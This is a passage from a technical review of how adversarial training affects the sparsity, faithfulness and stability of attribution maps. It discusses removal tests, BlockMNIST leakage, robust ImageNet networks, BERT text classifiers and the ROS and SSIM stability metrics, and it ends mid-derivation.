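$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x').$$

The left side limits the accuracy a retrained network can reach. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask's shape. The third cancels some of the second, but it falls to zero if the image reveals the mask exactly, as it does when all removed pixels have one distinctive colour.

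To see how much a mask can reveal, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 masks without pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one version of IG, compared with 85% for a network trained on full images. They also ranked eight attribution methods twice, by removing the most important pixels first and by removing the least important first. When they filled the gaps with the average colour, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.01. With ROAD's less visible filling, it rose to 0.61.

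DiffROAR has the same weakness because it sets removed pixels to zero. Shah and colleagues argue that the filling can't matter because they treat every image alike, and their CIFAR-10 results did not change when they filled the gaps with random noise. But the masks still differ from image to image, and noise is easy to spot in a photograph. The gradients of robust networks often trace the object, so the outline of the top-ranked pixels could reveal the class and raise the score. The outline of the bottom-ranked pixels could also reveal the class, which would lower the score. The net effect is uncertain, and mask shapes could explain some of the negative scores for natural ResNets.

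Researchers still consider this problem unresolved. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) argues that removal tests let information about the class leak through the mask, and *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) adds a ROAD evaluation to reduce this leak. Repeating the DiffROAR comparison with ROAD's method of filling in masked pixels would show how much of the gap between natural and robust networks remains.

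### A digit and a patch that swap places

Planting the signal avoids both problems, because the experimenter knows where the information is and doesn't need to retrain anything. Shah and colleagues built a dataset called BlockMNIST for this purpose. Each image has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square patch of straight and slanted lines unrelated to the class. The digit is on top in a random half of the images.

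Naturally and adversarially trained networks both classified 99.99% of test images correctly. Setting every pixel in the patch's block to zero changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the input gradients of the naturally trained networks highlighted both the patch and the digit, while those of the ℓ2-robust networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues explain this by feature leakage, in which the attribution for one image highlights places where the signal lies in other images. Digits appear in both positions across the dataset, so a natural network's gradient highlights both positions in every image.

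They tested the idea with a control dataset in which the digit was always on top. Natural networks trained on it had gradients that highlighted the digit and not the patch. The patch was the same as in the original dataset, so the patch alone can't explain why gradients highlighted it there. These networks were about 55% accurate on images with the digit at the bottom, barely better than guessing, so they had learned to detect digits only at the top.

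The contrast between natural and robust networks also appeared with other pairs of digits, with all ten digits, and with attribution methods other than input gradients. On natural networks, leakage occurred with all five of the other methods tested: IG, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation, layer-wise relevance propagation (which passes the output score back through the network by fixed rules) and occlusion (which covers small regions and records the change in output). On robust networks, only layer-wise relevance propagation leaked, and only on ResNet18.

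### Leakage in a ten-coordinate example

Shah and colleagues also studied leakage mathematically, in a simplified dataset. In its smallest version, each input has ten coordinates and a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$. One of the first five coordinates, chosen at random, equals $y$, and the other nine are zero, so the last five never contain a signal.

Their Theorem 1 covers networks with a single, infinitely wide hidden layer. If gradient descent on such a network converges, it reaches a max-margin classifier, one that makes the smallest margin on the data as large as possible for a given size of weights. They prove that at least one max-margin classifier has a loss gradient that is equally large on every coordinate that ever contains the signal and zero on the rest. The general version replaces coordinates with blocks and allows a little noise. Other max-margin classifiers could have different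 gradients, but when the group trained a network with 10,000 hidden neurons on the ten-coordinate data, the network's gradient had the predicted form.

The classifier in the proof is simple. Let $s = x_1 + \dots + x_5$. Up to a constant factor, the output is

$$f(x) = \max(0, 1+s) - \max(0, 1-s),$$

which equals $2s$ when $s$ is between −1 and 1. The network just adds up the first five coordinates. Its gradient is equal on all five, so its Gini index is 0.5 for every input.

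For adversarial training, Shah and colleagues could not derive the max-margin classifier, so this half of the theory rests on a conjecture. They propose a network with the output

$$\tilde f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \bigl[\max(0, 3x_i - 1) - \max(0, -3x_i - 1)\bigr],$$

again up to a constant factor. This network ignores any coordinate between −1/3 and 1/3, so a small change to a zero has no effect. They prove that its gradient is non-zero only on the coordinate that carries the signal, which gives a Gini index of 0.9, the highest possible with ten coordinates. A network that they trained against ℓ∞ attacks with a budget of 0.35 also clearly highlighted that coordinate.

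Suppose the signal is $+1$. With a budget of 0.35, an attacker can lower all five coordinates and reduce $s$ from 1 to −0.75, so the summing network gets the label wrong. In the thresholded network, the signal still contributes 0.95 after the attack and the other four coordinates subtract only 0.05 each, so the output stays positive at 0.75. With a budget of 0.1, $s$ falls only to 0.5 and the summing network is still right. Training with a small budget therefore does much less to discourage leakage, which is consistent with the larger DiffROAR scores at larger budgets.

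The details of the conjecture need adjusting. Shah and colleagues state it for budgets close to 0.5, but with ten coordinates the proposed network fails at any budget above 0.4. The network's thresholds suit a budget of about 1/3.

An ℓ2 attacker also does more damage to the summing network, which fails at a budget of about 0.45, while the thresholded network fails at about 0.67. So ℓ2 training can favor a sparse gradient too, if the signal's position varies and the budget is large enough. This mechanism differs from the ℓ1 penalty that ℓ∞ attacks impose, and it may explain why ℓ2 training removed the leakage on BlockMNIST even though it did not make ResNet18's gradients sparser on CIFAR-10.

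The example also gives a way to check whether leakage explains the DiffROAR results. A retrained network is always right if the signal is among the coordinates it sees, and otherwise it is right half the time. Breaking ties at random, the scores in percentage points are:

| Coordinates kept | Summing network | Thresholded network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10 | 50 |
| 5 of 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 9 of 10 | 10 | 50 |

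Leakage lowers the score but doesn't make it negative, because a leaking gradient still ranks the five useful positions above the five useless ones. Leakage can therefore explain why natural networks score lower than robust ones, but not why the ResNets scored below zero on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10.

### Later measurements of leakage

Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, repeated the BlockMNIST comparison with IG. They measured leakage as the average ℓ2-norm of the IG scores in the patch's block:

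| Training | Leakage | Accuracy | Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 3.657 | 99.12% | 0% |
| Adversarial, one-step attack | 3.324 | 99.02% | 0% |
| Adversarial, projected gradient descent | 2.313 | 98.97% | 28.05% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 3.461 | 94.56% | 21.14% |
| Yang and colleagues' penalty | 2.259 | 93.05% | 29.36% |

Adversarial training with projected gradient descent reduced leakage by 37%, which supports the original finding, but much of it remained. The one-step version reduced leakage by only 9%, but that network had no resistance to the ℓ∞ attack, so the result is weak evidence about robust networks. The input-gradient penalty provides better evidence because it made the network fairly robust but hardly reduced leakage. Yang and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness is not sufficient to suppress leakage.

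Their measure depends on the overall size of the scores. If adversarial training made every IG score 37% smaller, leakage would fall by 37% even though the patch's share of the attribution stayed the same. Shah and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring the fraction of the highest-ranked pixels that lay in the patch's block. Robust networks leaked much less by that measure too.

Yang and colleagues' own penalty acts on the gradient of $\ln\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$, where $f_j$ is the logit for class $j$. Adding the same term to every logit changes this quantity by that term but doesn't change the predictions, so some of the leakage that the penalty removed may have come from such a term and never affected a prediction.

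Leakage can also fall without adversarial training. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) makes small, targeted edits to the weights of a trained network. Edits guided by a single cleaned image reduced BlockMNIST leakage from 3.597 to 2.417 and kept accuracy at 99.03%. This is close to what adversarial training achieved in the 2024 experiments.

### Whether a leaking gradient is wrong

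Both later papers treat leakage as a sign that the network relies on the patch, whereas Shah and colleagues hold that the network relies on the digit and the gradient is misleading. A third possibility is that the gradient correctly measures something other than reliance. A network that detects digits in both positions should respond if part of a digit appears where the patch is, and the gradient may be measuring that sensitivity.

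In the ten-coordinate example, the leaking gradient is exactly right in this sense, because the summing network responds equally to all five coordinates. The thresholded network's gradient is also right, but only for small changes. If an input has $+1$ in the first coordinate, changing the second from 0 to −1 reduces both networks' outputs to zero. The summing network's non-zero gradient on the second coordinate gives some indication of this, whereas the thresholded network's gradient there is zero. The thresholded network's sparser gradient better locates the evidence in this input, but it leaves out a position that also affects the output.

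Discussing this objection, Shah and colleagues accept that the effect seems natural in hindsight, but argue that it misleads people who use attributions to find out which parts of a given image mattered. Someone who saw a highlighted patch would probably conclude that it influenced the prediction. This is a fair criticism of using the gradient for that purpose, but it doesn't show that the gradient is unfaithful to the network.

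A method that compares the input with a baseline is better for measuring contributions. With an all-zero baseline, IG gives zero to every coordinate that is already zero, so in the ten-coordinate example it puts the whole score on the signal for both networks. Both Gini indices are then 0.9, and the robust network's advantage disappears. In BlockMNIST, however, the patch contains visible lines, which can have non-zero IG scores, so the leakage that Yang and colleagues measured with IG is harder to dismiss as mere sensitivity to digits that might have been there.

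The leakage may even be faithful. Blanking the patch rarely changed the predicted class, but when a network is almost always right, its score may be able to change a lot without changing the class. The occlusion results suggest that this happened, since occlusion directly measures how much the output changes when part of the image is covered, and it highlighted the patch in natural networks. If covering the patch lowers the network's score, an attribution that gives the patch some credit reflects a real, if minor, influence. Blanking the patch and recording the change in each network's class probabilities would show how much of the leakage is faithful.

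## Robust ImageNet networks across attribution methods, and evidence beyond images

Most experiments so far compared natural and robust networks using one or two kinds of attribution, usually the input gradient or IG. *How explainable are adversarially-robust CNNs?* (Nourelahi, Kotthoff and colleagues, 2022) applied nine methods to twelve ImageNet networks. Robust networks did better under methods that use the gradient at the pixels, but mostly not under the others. The comparison also showed that deletion and insertion scores depend heavily on a network's confidence. This makes the evidence from text classifiers harder to interpret, because it comes mainly from similar tests.

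### Twelve networks and nine attribution methods

Nourelahi and colleagues compared natural and adversarially trained versions of five convolutional architectures: AlexNet, GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, DenseNet-161 and MobileNet-v2. They added two ResNet-50 networks trained with AdvProp, which uses clean and altered images together. Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images by 11 to 21 percentage points. To keep misclassified images out of the main comparison, they chose 2,000 images per architecture that both the natural and the robust network classified correctly. Each image had a single labelled object covering at most half of the picture.

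Three of the attribution methods use the gradient with respect to the pixels: the input gradient, IG and a gradient-based version of SHAP. SHAP estimates a pixel's average effect over many combinations of present and absent pixels. Two others, CAM and its successor Grad-CAM, are class-activation methods. CAM weights the channels of the last convolutional layer by their connections to the class. Grad-CAM estimates those weights from gradients, so it works with more architectures.

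The other four methods change the image and record the output. RISE covers random parts of the image and gives credit to the parts that were visible when the score was high. LIME does much the same with patches of similar pixels. Meaningful Perturbation looks for the smallest region that destroys the prediction when blurred, and Extremal Perturbation combines the results for regions of several fixed sizes.

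Two of the tests use boxes that people drew around the objects. In the pointing game, a map is correct if its highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box. The localization test draws a second box around the map's high scores and counts the map as correct if the two boxes' overlap is more than half the total area they cover. Both tests measure plausibility, so a network that recognises boats by the water around them would fail both, even with a perfectly faithful attribution.

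### Which attributions improved

Averaged over the five architectures, the percentages of correct maps were:

| Method | Pointing, natural | Pointing, robust | Localization, natural | Localization, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 72.5 | 84.2 | 42.2 | 51.9 |
| IG | 79.2 | 85.3 | 44.1 | 45.8 |
| SHAP | 78.6 | 85.2 | 39.3 | 45.9 |
| Grad-CAM | 85.2 | 85.5 | 62.1 | 62.5 |
| CAM (three architectures) | 90.9 | 89.4 | 66.7 | 68.5 |
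| RISE | 91.8 | 91.1 | 50.9 | 62.6 |
| LIME | 79.5 | 76.5 | 45.9 | 45.1 |
| Meaningful Perturbation | 72.8 | 67.5 | 33.8 | 29.4 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 90.8 | 88.6 | 60.6 | 57.5 |

Robust networks scored higher on both tests with all three gradient-based methods. Scores barely changed for the two class-activation methods and got slightly worse for three of the four perturbation methods. This supports Nourelahi and colleagues' conclusion that robustness helps gradient-based methods but not the other two families, except that the localization score of RISE, a perturbation method, rose by nearly 12 points, more than that of any gradient-based method.

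RISE's settings may explain the exception. Nourelahi and colleagues tuned the perturbation methods separately for each network, and RISE worked best on robust networks with much coarser masks. Coarser masks highlight broader areas, which may fit a box better. RISE's gain disappeared on 2,000 random images, some of which the networks misclassified. Its localization score on these images was 43.1% for natural networks and 42.1% for robust ones, while the input gradient's score was still 6.7 points higher for robust networks.

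The size of the gradient-based gains depends on the architecture. In the pointing game, the input gradient improved by 20 to 22 points on ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161 but only 3 to 9 points on the others. IG's localization improved only slightly on average, but it rose by 10.8 points on ResNet-50 and fell by 7.2 on AlexNet. Nourelahi and colleagues report that the overall gain for gradient-based methods is statistically significant, but they tested only five pairs of networks, and other architectures could give quite different averages.

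Adversarial training may have improved the gradient-based maps by making the gradient a better guide to the network, without greatly changing which regions the network uses. On natural networks, RISE placed its highest score on the object 92% of the time, compared with 73% for the input gradient. RISE measures how the network's output changes when large parts of the image are hidden, so this result suggests that natural networks already depend mostly on the object, even though their gradients often fail to show it.

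This inference is tentative because two networks can use different pixels inside the same box. Box-based tests also favor smooth maps. Nourelahi and colleagues note that a Gaussian blob reaches about 52% localization accuracy on ImageNet, so they excluded large objects. They recommend Grad-CAM for any convolutional network. Its maps scored about the same on natural and robust networks, so anyone who only needs to know roughly which part of an image a network uses can apply it to a natural network instead of giving up accuracy for a robust one.

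### Training on both clean and altered images

AdvProp offers a way to improve gradient-based maps without losing accuracy. The four ResNet-50 networks compare as follows, with all values in per cent:

| Training | Accuracy | Input gradient, pointing | Input gradient, localization | IG, localization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 76.2 | 64.5 | 36.5 | 40.6 |
| AdvProp, one attack step | 77.3 | 75.6 | 48.9 | 51.8 |
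| AdvProp, five attack steps | 77.0 | 73.2 | 44.9 | 49.6 |
| Adversarial | 56.3 | 86.2 | 54.1 | 51.4 |

AdvProp with one attack step gave about half of adversarial training's gain in the pointing game and all of the gain in IG localization, and accuracy rose slightly. Nourelahi and colleagues conclude that AdvProp networks are not more explainable than fully robust ones, but recommend AdvProp networks over natural ones. This recommendation seems reasonable for users who want plausible gradient maps and can't give up 20 points of accuracy.

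The five-step network averaged 78.5% in the pointing game across eight attribution methods, slightly below the natural network's 80.1%. The shortfall comes from a single Grad-CAM score of 58.8%, whereas CAM scored 91.1% on the same network. The two methods have almost identical scores on the other ResNet-50 networks, except for a smaller gap on the one-step network, so the low score is probably an error. Replacing it with CAM's score would raise the five-step network's average to 82.6%.

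Nourelahi and colleagues also report puzzlingly high robustness for the AdvProp networks, which classified 69% and 74% of attacked images correctly, compared with 36% for the network trained only on altered images. If these figures are right, the most robust networks did not have the most plausible gradients. But such high robustness with no loss of ordinary accuracy would be remarkable, so the figures need checking with a stronger attack before anyone draws conclusions from them.

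### How confidence affects deletion and insertion scores

The other two tests were deletion and insertion, which record the probability of the class as pixels are removed or restored. Nourelahi and colleagues compared natural and robust networks in 43 combinations of architecture and attribution method. The robust network had the better deletion score and the worse insertion score in all of them, so the two scores can't both be reliable measures of how well the attributions rank pixels.

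Differences in confidence explain most of the contradiction. On the main test images, the natural networks gave the correct class an average probability of 0.78 to 0.90, compared with 0.41 to 0.66 for the robust ones. A curve that starts lower usually has less area under it, which is better for deletion and worse for insertion. Across networks, the rank correlation between average confidence and average deletion score was 0.88.

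Suppose two models rank the pixels identically, and deleting pixels in that order reduces their confidence in the same proportion. One starts at 0.95 and the other at 0.50:

| Pixels deleted | Share of confidence left | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.950 | 0.500 |
| 25% | 0.6 | 0.570 | 0.300 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 0.285 | 0.150 |
| 75% | 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
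| Area under the curve | 0.375 | 0.356 | 0.188 |

The less confident model gets a deletion score almost twice as good, although its attribution is no better. If restoring pixels in the same order brings back 40%, 70%, 90% and then all of each model's confidence, the more confident model gets the better insertion score, with an area of 0.594 against 0.313.

### What normalisation repairs and what it leaves

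Dividing each curve by its starting value fixes this example, because both deletion areas become 0.375. Nourelahi and colleagues don't make this correction, but dividing each network's average score by its average confidence gives a rough version of it. For the input gradient, the results are:

| Architecture | Deletion, natural | Deletion, robust | Insertion, natural | Insertion, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
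| AlexNet | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| DenseNet-161 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

With the input gradient, the robust networks' advantage in deletion disappears for every architecture except DenseNet-161, but they now do better in insertion on all five. With Grad-CAM, the natural networks still score better in insertion on four of the five. Like the tests based on boxes, the corrected insertion scores therefore show that robustness helps the input gradient but not Grad-CAM.

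Comparing methods within one network avoids the confidence problem. The input gradient had a lower insertion score than both Grad-CAM and RISE in all five natural networks, but a higher score than both in all five robust ones. This is some evidence that the gradients of robust networks rank pixels more faithfully, but deletion scores don't confirm it, because RISE still beat the input gradient on that metric in every robust network.

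The two tests may disagree because networks differ in how well they tolerate missing pixels, and normalisation doesn't correct for this difference. Gradient maps tend to be speckled, so inserting the highest-ranked pixels first produces scattered dots. A robust network may recognise an object from scattered dots more easily than a naturally trained one, whatever order the pixels are inserted in. Inserting pixels in random order would test this, but Nourelahi and colleagues report no such control.

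Normalisation also does not remove the distortion caused by the softmax function. Suppose deleting a group of pixels lowers the log odds of the class by 2 in both models. The first model's confidence falls from 0.95 to 0.72, so 76% of it remains. The second's falls from 0.50 to 0.12, so 24% remains. The less confident model therefore gets the better normalised score. Finally, as in the toy models at the start, a model that depends on fewer features can get a better deletion score even when both attributions are exact.

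### Text classifiers

Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, argues that the benefits seen on images may not carry over to other kinds of data. Robust features in images often match patterns people can see, but Cresswell writes that adversarial training can reduce the fidelity of explanations in other domains. Cresswell deliberately collects harmful interactions between safety goals, so the paper isn't a balanced review of this question.

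Cresswell's citations give this claim little direct support. For the difference between images and other data, Cresswell cites Jia and Liang's 2017 paper on adversarial tests of reading comprehension and Carlini and Wagner's 2018 paper on attacks against speech recognition. Both study attacks, not whether adversarial training changes attributions. For reduced fidelity, Cresswell cites a 2025 paper by Zhou and colleagues on adversarially trained convolutional networks in engineering, which is an odd choice for a claim about data other than images.

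Experiments on text give more direct evidence, but their results conflict. Li, He and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification*, fine-tuned BERT, a transformer language model, on six sets of reviews. Because words are discrete, the researchers perturbed the vectors that represent them. They penalised both the perturbation that most changed the model's own prediction and large input gradients. A further step, explanation-guided training, hid words with low IG scores and pushed the model's attention towards words with high scores.

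They measured sufficiency, which is high if the top-ranked words alone preserve the prediction, and comprehensiveness, which is high if removing those words destroys it. Both scores are relative to the effect of removing the whole text, which corrects for differences in starting confidence. Li and colleagues also scored a random ranking of the words. Subtracting its score from IG's shows how much IG adds:

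| Dataset | Sufficiency above random, ordinary training | With their method | Comprehensiveness above random, ordinary training | With their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST (films) | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| IMDB (films) | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Yelp (businesses) | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Amazon, digital music | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Amazon, pantry | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
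| Amazon, instruments | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Compared with a random ranking, IG improved clearly on the film and business reviews, but much less or not at all on the Amazon ones. On the instrument reviews, IG's raw sufficiency score rose from 0.17 to 0.58, but the random ranking's rose from 0.16 to 0.52, so most of the increase came from the model getting better at classifying a review from any handful of its words. DeepLIFT improved more on the same reviews, from 0.05 above random to 0.30 above.

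Most of the improvement seems to come from robustness. On SST, DeepLIFT's comprehensiveness was 0.52 with the full method, 0.44 without explanation-guided training and 0.17 without the robustness penalties. Li and colleagues didn't separate the effects of the adversarial and gradient penalties, so either could be responsible. They also trained new classifiers on only the top-ranked words. When DeepLIFT ranked the words, classifiers trained on the robust model's top words did better on all six datasets, but only by 0.4 to 3.5 points of F1, a measure of classification accuracy.

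*Robust Infidelity* covers more models and reports no consistent benefit. Its experiments used BERT and RoBERTa on four datasets, with adversarial training against four attacks that change words or characters, which makes 32 robust classifiers. Half of each training set was ordinary text and half was text altered by the attack. The fidelity score is higher when fewer words, masked in order of their IG scores, are enough to change the predicted class. On unaltered text, the scores were:

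| Dataset | BERT, natural | BERT, four robust models | RoBERTa, natural | RoBERTa, four robust models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (films) | 49.1 | 45.4 to 49.9 | 45.5 | 42.0 to 49.2 |
| Climate change tweets | 67.8 | 65.8 to 69.4 | 72.2 | 68.8 to 72.4 |
| Wikipedia toxic comments | 30.4 | 41.2 to 64.3 | 11.8 | 28.0 to 61.3 |
| Civil Comments | 10.3 | 32.1 to 80.5 | 5.0 | 60.3 to 86.9 |

The effect of adversarial training on fidelity depended on the dataset. Training raised or lowered fidelity by less than 4 points on the films and tweets, but raised it for all 16 models on the two toxicity datasets, sometimes by a very large amount.

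The large increases in fidelity are not good evidence of better explanations. About 91% of the Wikipedia comments are not toxic, and deleting words from a polite comment rarely makes it abusive. The natural RoBERTa model kept its prediction on 86% of these comments however many words were masked. *Robust Infidelity* describes this as arguably a strength, but it results in the worst possible fidelity score. The robust models changed their predictions more readily, perhaps because they had learned from training on altered text to classify garbled comments as toxic. If so, fidelity rose because the models became more sensitive to masking, not because IG ranked the words better.

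*Robust Infidelity* also cites earlier positive results. Yoo and Qi (2021) found that adversarial training raised faithfulness scores for text classifiers, though those scores also came from masking. Sadria, Layton and Bader (2023) reported that adversarial training brought explanations closer to known correct ones in data on gene activity in single cells. Comparing explanations with known answers avoids the problem of confidence, so this evidence is potentially stronger, although explanations that match the biology may not be faithful to the model.

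The text experiments cover only transformer classifiers, and Li and colleagues leave text generation and larger language models to later work. Nourelahi and colleagues don't include transformers in their comparison, so it doesn't show whether Grad-CAM and gradient-based methods would differ in the same way on image transformers. The tabular results on Mushroom and Spambase come from logistic regression, so they don't show what would happen in a deep network trained on the same data.

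## Sparsity, stability and faithfulness measured on the same models

Only a few of the experiments so far measured both sparsity and faithfulness, and they did little to test a third property, stability. An attribution is stable if it changes little when the input changes slightly. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) measured all three properties on the same networks. Adversarial training made attributions sparser in all six comparisons but more faithful in only three. Stability improved on one measure and worsened on another.

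### Six comparisons of sparsity and faithfulness

Bhusal and colleagues trained three convolutional networks on each of Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. One was trained naturally, one against ℓ∞ attacks, and one against the same attacks with an extra layer that smooths its internal signals. They computed attributions with the input gradient of the predicted class's logit and with IG from an all-zero baseline. They measured faithfulness with ROAD, removing the top-ranked pixels first. The ROAD score is the average drop in the model's output as more pixels are removed, so a higher score means a more faithful attribution.

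| Attribution | Dataset | Gini, natural | Gini, adversarial | ROAD, natural | ROAD, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Fashion-MNIST | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Input gradient | CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Input gradient | ImageNette | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| IG | Fashion-MNIST | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| IG | CIFAR-10 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
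| IG | ImageNette | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

The sparsity results agree with earlier ones. On Fashion-MNIST, IG's Gini index rose by 0.06, which matches the gain Chalasani and colleagues found with about the same attack budget.

The ROAD score rose in three comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell by 0.01 in two. The two falls are too small to show that adversarial training reduced faithfulness, especially as the paper does not report how much scores vary between training runs. The size of the gain in sparsity did not predict the change in faithfulness. The largest gain in Gini index, 0.20, came with a slightly lower ROAD score, while IG on ImageNette gained 0.07 in ROAD with a Gini gain of only 0.03. Across the six pairs, the correlation between the two changes is about −0.2, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few pairs.

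All these averages come from 1,000 test images per dataset that all three networks classified correctly. This makes the ROAD comparison fairer than the one on road signs, because all three start at the same accuracy. But choosing images this way doesn't correct for differences in how well the networks tolerate missing pixels, and Bhusal and colleagues describe no control with randomly chosen pixels.

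The restriction also excludes the images people may most want explained. Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy from 89.9% to 79.9% on Fashion-MNIST, from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette. The smoothed network classified 66.6% of ImageNette test images correctly, so at least a third were ineligible, and the natural network classified most of those correctly.

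The ImageNette result is also hard to reconcile with earlier work. Although the attack budget was a single grey level, adversarial training lowered accuracy by 25 points, and the network still classified only 12.2% of attacked images correctly. On the same dataset, Gong, Dou and Farnia trained against their weakest ℓ1 attack and raised the Gini index of the input gradient by 0.10 with no loss of accuracy. Adversarial training may have worked badly for this ResNet-18, in which case its Gini gain of 0.02 is weak evidence about robust networks in general.

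### Two measures of stability

To measure input-side stability, Bhusal and colleagues add random noise to an image, keep the noisy version only if the predicted class stays the same, and compare the two attribution maps using the structural similarity index (SSIM). SSIM compares two images patch by patch in brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 if they are identical. Naturally trained networks had the least stable maps on all three datasets, and adversarial training made the maps more stable. *SAM* (2020), a study of how attribution methods depend on their settings, had already found that noise changes the gradients of robust classifiers much less than those of ordinary ones.

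Output-side stability relates the change in the map to the change in the network's output. The measure, Relative Output Stability (ROS), comes from Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*. They argue that an attribution should change between two similar inputs if the model treats those inputs differently, so a measure that looks only at the inputs can penalise a faithful attribution. Write $\phi(x)$ for the attribution and $z(x)$ for the vector of logits. Then

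$$\mathrm{ROS}(x) = \max_{x'} \frac{\left\|\dfrac{\phi(x)-\phi(x')}{\phi(x)}\right\|}{\max\bigl(\|z(x)-z(x')\|,\; c\bigr)},$$

where $x'$ ranges over nearby inputs with the same predicted class, the division in the numerator is pixel by pixel, and $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A lower value is better. Adversarial training raised ROS in all six comparisons, by about 2 on Fashion-MNIST and by 0.04 to 0.23 on the other two datasets.

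Bhusal and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes attributions sparser but reduces their output-side stability. However, because of how ROS works, two ordinary effects of adversarial training can raise it without making the maps less stable, which suggests a less worrying explanation.

One is sparsity itself. Suppose a small change to an image moves 0.02 of the attribution from one pixel to another. If the map was (0.5, 0.5), it becomes (0.48, 0.52), and each score changes by 4%. If it was (0.99, 0.01), it becomes (0.97, 0.03), and the second score changes by 200%. The numerator of ROS is about 35 times larger in the second case, although the same amount of attribution moved. A sparse map is especially prone to this effect because many of its scores are near zero. For IG with a black baseline, the percentage change is undefined whenever noise brightens a black pixel, because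 that pixel's score started at zero.

The other is the size of the logits. Doubling every logit leaves the predicted classes unchanged. It also doubles the gradient at every input, so the percentage change in the map stays the same, but the denominator doubles and ROS halves. Robust networks are usually less confident, as Nourelahi and colleagues found on ImageNet, and they are designed to resist small changes to the input. Both make the denominator smaller and ROS larger.

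Agarwal and colleagues used ROS mainly to compare attribution methods on one model, where the logits and their scale are the same for every method. To compare two models, it would be better to report the change in the map and the change in the logits separately, and to measure the change in the map as a share of the whole map instead of pixel by pixel.

SSIM may err in the opposite direction. Two nearly blank patches get a high SSIM, so a sparse map can score well because most of it is empty before and after the noise. Comparing the maps of two unrelated images on the same network would show how much of the similarity comes from shared emptiness. If sparsity raises both SSIM and ROS, adversarial training would appear to improve stability as measured by SSIM and worsen it as measured by ROS, even if it changed only sparsity.

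The size of the damage is also unclear. Agarwal and colleagues plot the logarithm of their measures, and the values in Bhusal and colleagues' paper look like logarithms too. An ImageNette map has 150,528 scores, and if each changed by only 10%, the numerator of ROS would be about 39. If the natural network's value of 2.74 for the input gradient were a raw ROS, the logits would then have to move by about 14. If the values are natural logarithms, the rise from 11.03 to 13.12 for the input gradient on Fashion-MNIST is an eightfold increase, but the rise from 5.56 to 5.60 for IG on ImageNette is only 4%.

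### Curvature as a source of instability

A gradient map is unstable if the gradient itself changes quickly from one input to the next. Bhusal and colleagues work this out for a one-layer model $f(x) = H(\langle w, x\rangle)$ with a smooth activation function $H$, whose gradient is $H'(\langle w, x\rangle)\,w$. Moving to $x'$ changes only the factor $H'$, and that factor can change by at most the largest value of $|H''|$ times the change in $\langle w, x\rangle$, which is itself at most $\|w\|\,\|x'-x\|$. Multiplying by the length of $w$ gives

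$$\|\nabla f(x') - \nabla f(x)\| \le \sup|H''|\;\|w\|^2\,\|x'-x\| .$$

The second derivative $H''$ is the curvature of the activation function. The bound for IG with baseline $u$ also includes its slope:

$$\|\mathrm{IG}(x',u) - \mathrm{IG}(x,u)\| \le \Bigl(\sup|H'|\,\|w\| + \tfrac12\sup|H''|\,\|w\|^2\,\|x-u\|\Bigr)\|x'-x\| .$$

In a sigmoid model with weights (2, 0.5, 0.1), moving the input a distance of 0.1 can change the gradient by at most 0.041. Removing the two smaller weights makes the attribution as sparse as possible but lowers this bound only to 0.038. Halving all three original weights lowers the bound to 0.010 without changing sparsity. Stability in this model therefore depends far more on the size of the weights than on their number.

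The bound mainly motivates the experiments. In a one-layer model, every gradient is a multiple of $w$, so the map's intensity can change but its pixel ranking cannot. In a deep ReLU network, the curvature is zero almost everywhere and the gradient jumps at the borders between linear pieces, so a bound based on smooth curvature does not apply directly.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, connect curvature to adversarial training in any twice-differentiable network. For two classes and the logistic loss, they prove that

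$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{L}(x+\delta)\Bigr] \le \mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathcal{L}(x)\bigr] + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}\|\nabla f(x)\|_\star + \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sup_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\|\nabla^2 f(x+\delta)\|\Bigr].$$

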